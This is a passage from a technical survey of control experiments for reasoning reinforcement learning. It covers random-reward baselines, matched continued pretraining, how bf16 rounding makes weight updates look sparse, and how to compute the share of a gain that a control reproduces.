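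Even then, some things would remain unmatched. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO? (2026)* compares runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B in which extra credit within the answers was in its proper place with runs in which it was shuffled. According to the paper, the two can still differ in gradient size, clipping, how far the model's outputs drift and the steps Adam takes.

Schulz's results can't replace such an experiment. They come from two small models that played button games, with training limited to a few layers and 64 updates. Schulz rewarded an answer the model already knew and measured how fast it learned the next task, not how well it reasoned. Schulz suggests repeating a real post-training run with the rewards reassigned at random for a growing share of the prompts. If rewards that depend on the answers make later learning faster, the model should learn later tasks more slowly as that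 share grows. These runs would also show which internal changes shrink as the link between answers and rewards weakens, and which remain when there is no link left.

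## Continued pretraining with matched steps or tokens

A yoked twin still goes through reinforcement learning, but with another model's rewards. Matched continued pretraining instead trains a copy of the starting model on ordinary text, without reinforcement learning. If RLVR changed 5% of a model's weights, for example, researchers could use this control to check whether the same amount of training on encyclopedia articles would also have changed 5% of them.

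The model may learn a good deal from the continued pretraining text, so this control estimates the effect of further training in general rather than of training on noise.

### Which text to train on

More of the original pretraining mix is the most neutral data for this control, because the model has the least new to learn from it. But many developers don't publish their mix, and modern mixes contain a lot of mathematics, so they may teach some of the target skill. OLMo also responded differently to random rewards when its data changed.

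Text from an unrelated domain is further from the target skill, but it can make the model forget something useful. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, set the precedent with RoBERTa, an early language model. They continued its pretraining for 12,500 steps on one of four domains, then fine-tuned it on classification tasks. To check whether any extra text would have helped, they also tested each task on a model trained on a mismatched domain, such as news for a computer-science task. Four of their eight tasks show the range of results (F1 scores, averaged over five seeds):

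| Task | No extra pretraining | Relevant text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Chemical and protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Continued pretraining on irrelevant text, the control, lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, left one unchanged and raised two. On partisan news, relevant text beat irrelevant text by 11.8 points, but 10.2 of those points came from the control getting worse. Comparing relevant text only with the control would have made it look far more useful than it was. The runs had the same number of steps but different numbers of tokens, since each made about one pass through its corpus and the corpora ranged from 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens.

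The model's own answers are a third possible source. The experimenter samples answers to the reinforcement learning questions and trains the model to predict all of them, right or wrong. This keeps the questions and the style of the text, which neither of the other choices does. If π(y) is the probability of answer y, the average gradient on fresh samples is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

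Any change in the model then starts as sampling noise, much as it does under random rewards without clipping. This is no longer true if the experimenter reuses stored answers, because the model begins to memorize them, or samples only the more probable tokens, because that trains the model to be more confident.

### Steps, tokens and compute

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, convert a GRPO run, including the sampling of its answers, into the number of pretraining tokens that would cost the same:

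$$T = \left(\frac{4}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{3}\right) N\,r\,L$$

N is the number of questions, r the number of answers to each, and L the length of a question and answer in tokens. γ is 1 if a reference model also processes every answer, as a KL penalty requires, and 0 otherwise.

The runs of Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, make a useful example. Their reinforcement learning lasted 1,000 steps, each with 16 answers to 64 questions, and used a KL penalty. At roughly 2,000 tokens per answer, about what their 8-billion-parameter Granite model writes on mathematics problems, the run processes 2.0 billion tokens. Their settings for training on ordinary text imply batches of about 1.05 million tokens. A control with those batches would look like this:

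| Quantity matched | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1.0 billion |
| Tokens | about 1,950 | 2.0 billion |
| Compute | about 3,250 | 3.4 billion |

Doubling the batch size would match both steps and tokens, but the control would use only three-fifths of the computation. The learning rate is even harder to match. Runwal and colleagues used a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary text. A control at the lower rate may learn almost nothing from its text, while at the higher rate its weights can move up to 100 times as far per update.

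How much this matters is clear from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, who ran both a token-matched and a compute-matched control. In their method, a model writes a short thought before predicting a token, and the reward is the amount by which the thought raises the true token's log-probability. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way and compared it with ordinary next-token training on the same reasoning-heavy dataset. The update counts for the controls follow from their batch size of 6 million tokens:

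| Run | Tokens | Updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 34.2 |
| Next-token training, same tokens | 170 million | about 28 | 35.0 |
| Next-token training, same compute | 6 billion | about 1,000 | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 200 | 43.4 |

The token-matched control reproduced 9% of the gain and the compute-matched control 42%. The token-matched model could hardly have changed much, since it received only 28 updates at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Both controls trained on reasoning data, so they test what the reward added but don't test the effect of training on unrelated text.

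*LoopRPT* (2026) comes closer to a matched pair for RLVR. It starts from Ouro, a model that passes each text through the same layers several times, and trains copies with either next-token prediction or GRPO, using the same mathematics data, number of steps and schedule. On the 1.4-billion-parameter version, next-token training changed most scores little but raised MATH-500 from 20.6% to 29.4%. The GRPO copy collapsed, falling from 78.2% to 4.2% on GSM8K, so we can learn little from the comparison about successful reinforcement learning. The paper calls these controls compute-matched, although only the GRPO run has to sample answers.

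### Restarting the learning rate

Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, and raising it again disturbs the model even if the text stays the same. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this by continuing to train a model on the Pile, the text collection used to pretrain it. Its loss on the Pile rose at first and fell later, much as it did with new text. The paper suggests that the model may leave a loss minimum as the rate rises and return toward it as the rate decays.

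*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two effects. With a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when training continued on the Pile, and by 0.35 when it switched to another collection. So even with no new text, the loss rose by more than a quarter as much. These figures measure loss rather than weights, but the loss can't rise unless the weights change.

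The size of the disturbance depends on the learning-rate schedule and the data. According to *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025), a higher peak learning rate makes a model learn new text faster but raises its loss on the old text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar spike at the start of fine-tuning and finds that it is smaller when the new data includes some of the original text.

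Restarting the optimizer itself affects training. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) notes that researchers commonly reset it when they start from a downloaded model. Right after a reset, Adam's running averages contain only one gradient, so the first update moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

A control for RLVR should copy the target run's schedule, including any warmup and optimizer reset. Otherwise, a difference in how far the two models moved may come only from their different learning rates at the start.

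### PRISM: large and small changes

PRISM contains the most detailed recent measurements of how continued training and reinforcement learning each change the same model. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained seven base models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and, in the fullest mix, science. They then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO), using questions from the same three subjects. They also applied GRPO to several of the base models without mid-training.

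They compared the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. Granite is an ordinary transformer, while Nemotron-H replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Below, "distance" means the size of the weight change relative to the original weights, and "barely changed" means that a weight changed by less than 1%.

| Training | Granite: distance | Granite: barely changed | Nemotron-H: distance | Nemotron-H: barely changed |
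|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.175 | 9.3% | 0.112 | 2.7% |
| GRPO after mid-training | 0.0003 | 95.9% | 0.0003 | 93.5% |
| GRPO on the base model | 0.0004 | 96.0% | 0.0002 | 94.2% |

Mid-training moved the weights 580 times as far as reinforcement learning with GRPO did in Granite, and 370 times as far in Nemotron-H. Runwal and colleagues describe mid-training as a dense restructuring and reinforcement learning as a sparse refinement. But mid-training also ran for 25 times as many steps, with a peak learning rate 100 times as high.

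A rough calculation, based only on the learning-rate schedules and not on what either stage taught, suggests that these settings could explain the gap. If each update moves a weight by about the learning rate, in a direction unrelated to the other updates, the total distance grows with the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates. Under the two published schedules, the distances would differ by a factor of about 550. Real updates aren't independent, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

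Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, complicates the count of changed weights. At the mid-training settings, it would shrink them by 6–7% in total if the gradients didn't offset it. That alone would push the affected weights past the 1% threshold.

### The same distance from different starting points

Most of the movement during GRPO came in the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. The learning rate fell linearly throughout, which could explain this pattern. If it fell to zero, a random walk would cover 89% of its final distance by step 400 and a steady push in one direction would cover 64%, and the observed 80% lies between them. The early movement therefore doesn't show that the model had learned most of what it was going to learn by then, although its scores did rise fastest early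 on.

The curves for distance and for barely changed weights were also nearly the same whether GRPO started from the base model or the mid-trained one, but the final scores differed. Without mid-training, Granite finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science, and its scores on the AIME competition stayed near zero.

The equal distances are more surprising given how Runwal and colleagues chose the questions. They selected mathematics questions that mid-trained Granite had answered correctly exactly once in 16 attempts. The much weaker base model must have failed many of them every time, so GRPO had no correct answers to reward on those questions. The base model still moved just as far, perhaps because Adam enlarges small gradients.

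The measurements show that reinforcement learning made changes of similar size in similar parts of the network from different starting points. For example, GRPO changed 5.7% of the weights in one type of attention matrix after mid-training and 7.5% without it. This doesn't establish the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that reinforcement learning "applies identical weight changes regardless of starting point". The measurements don't include the direction of the changes, so an update that improves the model and its exact reverse would give the same figures.

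Mid-training runs with the same number of tokens and the same settings can change the weights by similar amounts but in different directions. One run used mathematics and code, and the other added science. In Granite, the two weight changes were almost equal in size (0.177 and 0.175), but their cosine similarity was only 0.52. In Nemotron-H, it was 0.62. After identical GRPO training on mathematics and code, the Granite model whose mid-training included science scored 52.9% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 35.5% for the other.

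This pair is a proper matched control for adding science data. Repeating one mix with its data in a different order would strengthen it, because two runs on the same data can also diverge, as they did in Altaf's preference experiment.

Activation measures can miss important changes too. Runwal and colleagues averaged each text's activations over all its tokens, then used CKA to compare the models before and after GRPO. Similarity stayed above 0.998 at every layer, even though Nemotron-H's success rate on 200 mathematics problems rose from 61.6% to 83.0%. Averaging over a whole text can hide a change at a few positions, such as the one where the answer begins.

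### The missing comparison

PRISM's mid-training can't serve as a content-free control for its reinforcement learning, because it teaches much of the skill that the reinforcement learning was meant to improve. The mid-training text includes worked solutions in mathematics, code and science, and mid-training alone raised Granite's MATH-500 score from 26.1% to 81.1%. Mid-training also differs from the GRPO reinforcement learning runs in steps, tokens, computation and learning rate.

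No published study appears to compare the weights, activations or features of a reasoning reinforcement learning run with those of matched continued pretraining. *RLP* and *LoopRPT* compare matched runs but report only test scores. PRISM includes internal measurements without a matched run.

A good first test would be to train the Granite base model for 1,000 steps on the general web text from PRISM's mix, using the GRPO run's optimizer settings and learning-rate schedule. If learning rate explains most of how far the weights move, they should also move by about 0.0003 to 0.0004 here, and a similar share should barely change. Training a second copy on its own answers, without rewards, would test whether the questions and the style of the answers matter. Both comparisons should include the direction of the weight changes, with repeated runs to show how much direction varies by chance.

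## Weight and feature changes credited to reasoning reinforcement learning

Since 2025, several studies have described what looks like a distinctive pattern of internal changes from reasoning reinforcement learning. The training changes few weights, tends to change the same ones from run to run, barely alters the main structure of each weight matrix and adds few new features. None of these studies appears to include a run with random rewards or any other content-free control. They mostly compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning or with chance, and neither comparison can show whether the changes depend on rewarding correct answers.

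### Few weights change

The first of these findings came in 2025, when Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *Do We Need Adam?*, a 2026 follow-up by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, puts the share of weights that reinforcement learning changes at about 20%, and other papers quote a range of 5% to 30%.

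*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on public models. In 12 models trained with reinforcement learning, between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three fine-tuned models.

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on how a change is defined. A common rule ignores any difference below 0.00001. But for weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring values in the bf16 format are closer together than that, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still be counted as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues count every change in the stored value and find that 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B are unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed cutoff to the same model and reports 77.4%. It also lists a fine-tuned model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RLVR model with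 only 47%, so sparsity doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of training.

### How rounding hides small steps

The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 1/128 (about 0.0078) and 1/64 (about 0.0156), the values are 0.0078/128, or about 0.00006, apart. If an update changes a weight of about 0.01 by 0.000001, the change is much less than half that gap, so rounding to the nearest value leaves the stored weight unchanged.

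In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (February 2026), Miahi and Belilovsky measured how often rounding leaves a weight unchanged after a training step. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% were unchanged after rounding.

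They trace this to Adam and the small learning rate. Adam usually moves a weight by about the learning rate, and with standard settings by at most ten times that much. A step changes the stored value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky predict from the sizes of the weights alone that 95–98% of them should stay the same at each step. Systems such as *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) already use this to save bandwidth, sending only the changed weights to the machines that generate answers.

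Small steps can add up over a whole run because training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a finer 32-bit format. A weight of 0.01 needs about 31 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction to reach the halfway point to the next bf16 value. If each step goes up or down at random, the weight typically needs roughly 950 steps (about 31²).

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the sparsity, precisely because the finer copy preserves small steps. They infer that training must consistently favor some parts of the network. But a random walk can leave most stored weights unchanged without favoring any part. Shao and colleagues made 2,400 updates at a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their 300-step runs. By the same random-walk estimate as for PRISM's weight distances, a weight typically ends up 0.000024 from where it started. The chance that its stored value is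 unchanged then depends on its size:

| Size of weight | Gap between stored values | Chance of no stored change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 24% |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 79% |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 99% |

Most of the weights that Miahi and Belilovsky examined are larger than about 0.008. The weight changes from a random-reward run should therefore look sparse too, if the run uses the same optimizer, learning rate and number of updates as an RLVR run. Nobody appears to have published this measurement. The prediction could fail if random rewards produce much denser changes by updating on more questions. Anyone who has the models that Shao and colleagues trained with correct and random rewards could test it without new training.

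Results from Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the share of changed weights may be a poor measure of learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in two runs with the same questions and reward rule, changing only the optimizer and its learning rate. One run used AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and the other used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the step for each weight. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, but their average scores were 55.6 and 55.8. The study uses the fixed cutoff, which may exaggerate the gap in changed weights by missing changes to small weights.

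Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. In supervised fine-tuning the two pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but in RLVR the similarity was −0.007. They attribute the low similarity in RLVR to the model's constantly changing training data. It would also be expected if noise dominates individual RLVR gradients, and in that case correct and random rewards should move the weights by similar amounts.

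### Different runs change the same weights

*The Path Not Taken* goes beyond counting changed weights and examines where the changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights had changed in layer 13 of five public models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. They measured the overlap between two runs with the Jaccard index, the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one.

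The average index was between 0.55 and 0.60 for each type of weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for independently chosen positions. In a typical matrix, about 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, compared with 60% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along rows and columns, and the stripes appeared early and persisted. The paper describes the five datasets as disjoint, but its table lists the same data mix for the models NV-ProRL and NV-ProRL-v2.

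Assuming that runs change weights at independent positions gives a weak baseline, because small weights change more easily in every run. Suppose a matrix has equal numbers of weights of the four sizes in the table above, and two runs move them in unrelated random directions. The expected Jaccard index is then about 0.42, compared with a baseline of 0.23. Rounding can thus produce more excess overlap than Zhu and colleagues observed, even when the runs share only their starting weights. Their results fit this, since the changes fell on small weights more often than chance would predict. Rounding may not explain the stripes, although rows and columns can also differ in typical weight size.

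In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some attention weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. Neither operation affects the model's answers. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the starting weights determine where changes appear. But rotation changes which individual weights are small, and reordering moves each head's weights to new positions, so the overlap should fall regardless of the rewards.

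The same patterns appeared in models trained to search the web or shop online, and in models trained on human preferences with DPO, so they are evidently not specific to reasoning. The random updates that Mao and colleagues analyzed also depend on the model and the prompts, which is another reason to expect random rewards to change many of the same weights.

Training runs that change the same weights don't necessarily change them in the same direction. In a study of merging trained models, Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RLVR models, each pair with a shared starting point. In nearly every layer, the weight changes of the two models in a pair were almost at right angles. Merging RLVR models also lowered their scores on grade-school mathematics, whereas merging fine-tuned models raised theirs. Wu and colleagues suggest that each model learns its own shortcut. However, two mostly random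 updates would also be nearly perpendicular. Comparing a pair of models trained with random rewards would show how much of the separation is noise.

### The spectrum of the weights and of the update

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The matrix's singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and together they form its spectrum. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR leaves the spectrum of the model's weights almost unchanged and barely rotates the strongest patterns, while supervised fine-tuning changes the spectrum and rotates those patterns much more. One comparison was between fine-tuned and RLVR versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model that had similar mathematics scores.

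They didn't match the size of the two updates, and size limits how far the spectrum can shift. If W is the original matrix, ΔW the update and σ the list of singular values, a standard theorem that the paper itself uses implies

$$\frac{\lVert\sigma(W+\Delta W)-\sigma(W)\rVert}{\lVert\sigma(W)\rVert} \le \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The right-hand side is the weight distance, which was about 0.0003 for the whole network in PRISM's GRPO runs. Any update that small to a given matrix can shift that matrix's spectrum by at most 0.03%, whether or not the model learns anything from it. A random-reward run that moves the weights about as far would have to preserve the spectrum about as well.

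Zhu and colleagues also report that RLVR is less likely to change "principal" weights, those with the largest values after reducing a matrix to its strongest patterns. These weights tend to be large in the original matrix too, and a large weight needs a bigger update, or rounding will leave its stored value unchanged. When the researchers excluded the small weights from the principal group, RLVR was even less likely to change the rest, as rounding would predict. Comparing principal weights with other weights of equal size would show whether rounding alone explains the result.

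Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked instead at the singular values of the weight update. They found a consistent pattern across RLVR models, with one large value, a rapid initial fall and then an almost straight decline. They take the regular tail as evidence that it is a systematic product of training rather than random noise. But the singular values of a large square matrix of independent random numbers also show a short, steep fall and then a nearly straight decline, so only the large first value clearly distinguishes the update from that kind of noise.

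Even the large first value may not require informative rewards. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix, before clipping, has the form

$$A\,\boldsymbol{\delta}\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}$$

where A is the advantage, **x** is the activation entering the matrix and **δ** measures how the matrix's output affects the token's log-probability. If the activations share a common component, each token contributes a pattern with the same row, and together these form one strong pattern. Random advantages make the column of this pattern random, but they don't remove it from any single run. Adam's rescaling complicates the argument. Still, Altaf's half-swapped DPO run, which had no net preference to learn, produced an update about as concentrated as the real one. The optimizer matters here too: in the mathematics runs by Mukherjee and colleagues, switching from AdamW to SGD cut the effective rank of the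 update for Qwen3-8B from 88.5 to 26.1 on their scale.

Ye and colleagues build on a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, which they cite as showing that the update's strongest pattern alone, enlarged to the size of the whole update, retains nearly all the gain in reasoning. They tested a version of this during training. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its enlarged strongest pattern, then continued training. The models earned lower rewards on the training questions than with ordinary GRPO, but did only slightly worse on the test questions.

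They also argue that the discarded patterns preserve general knowledge and safety, because models reduced to the strongest pattern usually did worse on tests of both. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, one model's score fell from 74.3% to 71.2% after the reduction. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently its starting model, scored 74.6% with no update, so the enlarged pattern must itself have done damage. If a pattern holds 5% of an update's squared size, enlarging it to the size of the full update multiplies it by about 4.5. Adding a random pattern of the same size would show whether any change that large does similar damage.

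### Training a random 1% of the weights

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that RLVR can work when it trains only a small share of the weights, and that it hardly matters which ones. They trained a random 1% of the weights with real rewards and froze the rest, repeating this with 20 random selections for each task on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the selections matched or beat full training, although any two had only about 1% of their weights in common. Performance held up fairly well with as little as 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

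The other random selections in this experiment control for location. They show that no special set of weights is necessary, and that the overlap between ordinary RLVR runs doesn't identify weights that reasoning depends on. However, training only the first or last layer worked less well than training a random selection. Adewuyi and colleagues also saw more runs collapse than with full training.

Zhu and colleagues tested location in a similar way. They trained the 74% of weights selected using their theory, and separately a random 74%. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics tests was 56.2 for the selected weights and 55.3 for the random ones. After 500 steps, the averages were 58.4 and 56.9. That suggests a small advantage for the selected weights, but the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

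The runs that trained a random 1% of the weights used a learning rate 100 times as high as full training. By the random-walk estimate, moving a hundredth of the weights 100 times as far makes the total distance √0.01 × 100 = 10 times as large. So two models can reach similar scores with very different weight distances and shares of changed weights.

A random-reward version of this experiment would instead measure how much of the improvement depends on rewarding correct answers. That is an open question for these models, because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B improves on MATH-500 even with rewards for wrong answers.

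### Features that belong to one model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once on worked solutions from a larger model. For each feature of the crosscoder, they compared how strongly it contributes to the activations of the trained model and the base model:

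$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}$$

The two vectors are the directions the feature adds to each model's activations. A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and 1 means only the trained model uses it. Most features were near 0.5 in both comparisons. Fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, while GRPO produced few. A crosscoder trained on the base, fine-tuned and GRPO models together showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

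Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's features, but they report no weight distances. Their fine-tuning also differed from their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, in two other ways. It used a learning rate 50 times as high, and it trained the models on another model's writing instead of their own. Either difference could produce more new features. A random-reward run would share GRPO's low learning rate and also train on the model's own answers, so it would probably produce few new features too.

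The paper also tracks the 50 most distinctive features through training. In the fine-tuned model, many features stayed on the list, while in the GRPO model the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until late in training. The paper interprets this as continuing exploration. But if few features differ much from the base model, small fluctuations can decide which ones make the top 50. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and the paper warns that separately trained crosscoders can learn different features. The stable results for fine-tuning suggest that features could still be matched across crosscoders, at least when the changes were large.

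Next, Shi and colleagues looked for features that help the GRPO model with other subjects. From five question-answering tests, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They then kept the features that were consistently more active in the GRPO model on these questions, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Turning these features off made the GRPO models miss 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Turning them up in the base models let them answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

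Like the wrong-to-right questions that Yan and colleagues used, this selection makes both results look stronger than they are, because the GRPO model's score can only fall from 100% and the base model's can only rise from 0%. On two further tests, turning the features up raised the base models' scores to 23–24% on LogiQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and to 28–33% on PIQA, where guessing between two would give about 50%. Some gains on the original five tests are well above guessing, so the features may have a real effect there. But the paper reports no comparison with turning other, similarly active features off or up in the same way.

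### Four comparisons for four questions

Selecting random weights tests whether the weights' location matters, either in the pattern of changes or for learning. Disabling random neurons or features tests whether the chosen ones matter more than others in the trained model. A supervised run tests whether learning from rewards differs from imitating solutions. Only a run with uninformative rewards tests whether the change depends on the information the rewards carry about the answers.

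A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose researchers find features that make an RLVR-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python. Disabling them might lower the model's score far more than disabling random features would, and they might be no stronger in a fine-tuned model than in the base model. But random rewards also make this model write more Python, so training with them would probably strengthen the same features. The features would then be important for the model's answers but not specific to training that rewards correct ones.

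The table ranks the findings by how likely a random-reward run is to reproduce them, from most to least likely. The ranking is for runs with the same model, prompts, optimizer settings and number of updates. Every entry in the last column is a prediction.

| Finding | Compared with | Random-reward run reported | Would random rewards reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few stored weights change | Supervised fine-tuning, other optimizers | No | Almost certainly, through small steps and rounding |
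| The weights' spectrum barely shifts | Supervised fine-tuning | No | Almost certainly, if the update is as small |
| Runs change overlapping weights | Independent positions | No | Very likely, because the starting weights are the same |
| The update has one strong pattern and a long tail | Other RLVR models | No | Likely, given the DPO control |
| Few features belong only to the RLVR model | Supervised fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | No | Likely, because the update is small |
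| A random 1% of weights matches full training | Full training, single layers | No | Only on models that random rewards improve |
| The strongest pattern carries the mathematics gain | The full update | No | Unlikely, except on such models |
| Selected features improve answers in other subjects | The same model without the intervention | No | Least likely, if the effect exceeds that of random features |

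The closest existing measurements don't settle any row. Altaf's control covers preference training. Mao and colleagues report LoRA weight sizes, and Yan and colleagues report a circuit, but neither group reports matching measurements for correct rewards.

### Why direction says more than amount

The top five rows measure how much changed, or where. Most of these measurements, like PRISM's, would be nearly the same for a helpful update and its exact reverse.

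A simple model of training shows the advantage of measuring direction. Suppose every update has random noise of length 1, and correct rewards add a push of length 0.005 that always points the same way. After 2,400 updates, the noise has moved the model by about √2,400 ≈ 49, and the push has moved it by 12. The total distance is √(49² + 12²) ≈ 50.4, only 3% more than in a run with random rewards and no push, so anyone comparing weight distances would probably consider the runs equivalent. But the correct-reward model has moved 12 units in the direction of the push, and the random-reward model has hardly moved in that direction at all, unless the noise happens to add up that way.

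In this example, two correct-reward runs with different noise would have a cosine similarity of only 0.06. The nearly perpendicular updates that Wu and colleagues found could therefore still share a useful component. Researchers could look for it by averaging the weight changes over several correct-reward runs, which cancels much of the noise, and checking whether new correct-reward runs move further along that average than new random-reward runs do.

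Evidence about function is even more specific, because an intervention can test whether a change improves answers. But random rewards can also improve answers, as they do in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and clipping could push the random-reward runs in a common direction of their own. The cleanest tests would use a model such as OLMo2-7B, which Shao and colleagues found improved substantially with correct rewards but hardly at all with spurious ones.

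## Calculating the share of a change that a control reproduces

A random-reward run can move a model's weights 80% as far as a run with correct rewards but in an almost unrelated direction, so 80% is not necessarily the share of the change that random rewards reproduce. Any such percentage depends on what the runs had in common, which quantities the researchers divide and what scale they use.

### What the experiments matched

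| Experiment | Held fixed | Removed | Measured | Left unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goerttler and Obermayer, random labels | Network, images, optimizer | Link between image and label | Activations (CKA) | How much the network must memorize |
| Altaf, half-swapped preferences | Answer pairs, amount of training | Net preference, though half the labels stay real | Size and directions of weight changes | How easy the labels are to fit |
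| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | Questions, GRPO settings | Answer checking | Scores, use of code | Sampled answers, number and timing of rewards |
| Wu and colleagues, new arithmetic problems | Questions, starting model | Answer checking | Scores, overlap between answers | Sampled answers, distribution of rewards |
| Mao and colleagues, OLMo checkpoints | Checkpoint, questions, number of updates | Answer checking | Scores | Sampled answers, number of rewards, an extra loss term |
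| Schulz, sampled answers | Starting model, rewards and their order | Link between rewards and answers | Speed of learning the next task | Answers practiced |
| Schulz, fixed answers | Starting model, answers, number of rewards | Link between rewards and answers | Speed of learning the next task | How consistently the updates push one way |
| Yan and colleagues, circuit analysis | Starting model | Correct rewards | Patching, resets, steering | No internal measurements of a correct-reward run |
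| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, next-token training | Starting model, dataset, tokens or compute | Reward for useful thoughts | Scores | Number of updates |
| Runwal and colleagues, mid-training and GRPO | Starting model | No single signal | Weights, activations, scores | Steps, tokens, learning rate, content |

The random-reward experiments mostly report scores, so readers can usually calculate only the share of the score gain that a control reproduces. Averaging these shares across studies would make little sense. Gupta and Joshi point out that the studies used different prompts, clipping and models, and any of these can change how much a control's score rises.

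### Shares of a score gain

For scores, the usual calculation divides the control's gain by the target's:

$$\text{score share} = \frac{J_{\text{control}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{target}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards added 21.4 points and correct rewards added 29.1, so the control reproduced 74% of the gain. On OLMo2-7B at the end of pretraining, random rewards added 4.3 points and correct rewards added 79.5, a share of 5%. The share differs too much between these models for a researcher to assume a typical value for an untested one.

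The share also depends on the scale used to measure the change. Statisticians often compare percentages by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale the Qwen share falls slightly, to 69%, while the OLMo share rises from 5% to 20%, because going from 2.5% to 6.8% nearly triples the odds of a right answer. Percentage points are easier to interpret if the question is how many more problems the model solves. Either scale is defensible if researchers choose it before seeing the results.

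The share is meaningless when the target run's gain is small. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo2-7B gained 0.5 points from random rewards and 0.4 from correct ones, which gives a share of 125% even though both gains are close to zero.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, calculated how much of RLVR's gain on other subjects comes from answer format. Programs that score answers often look first for a boxed answer, and RLVR teaches models to use the box. Lyu scored the same stored outputs again with a program that also reads answers stated in ordinary text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so answer format accounted for 82% of the original gain.

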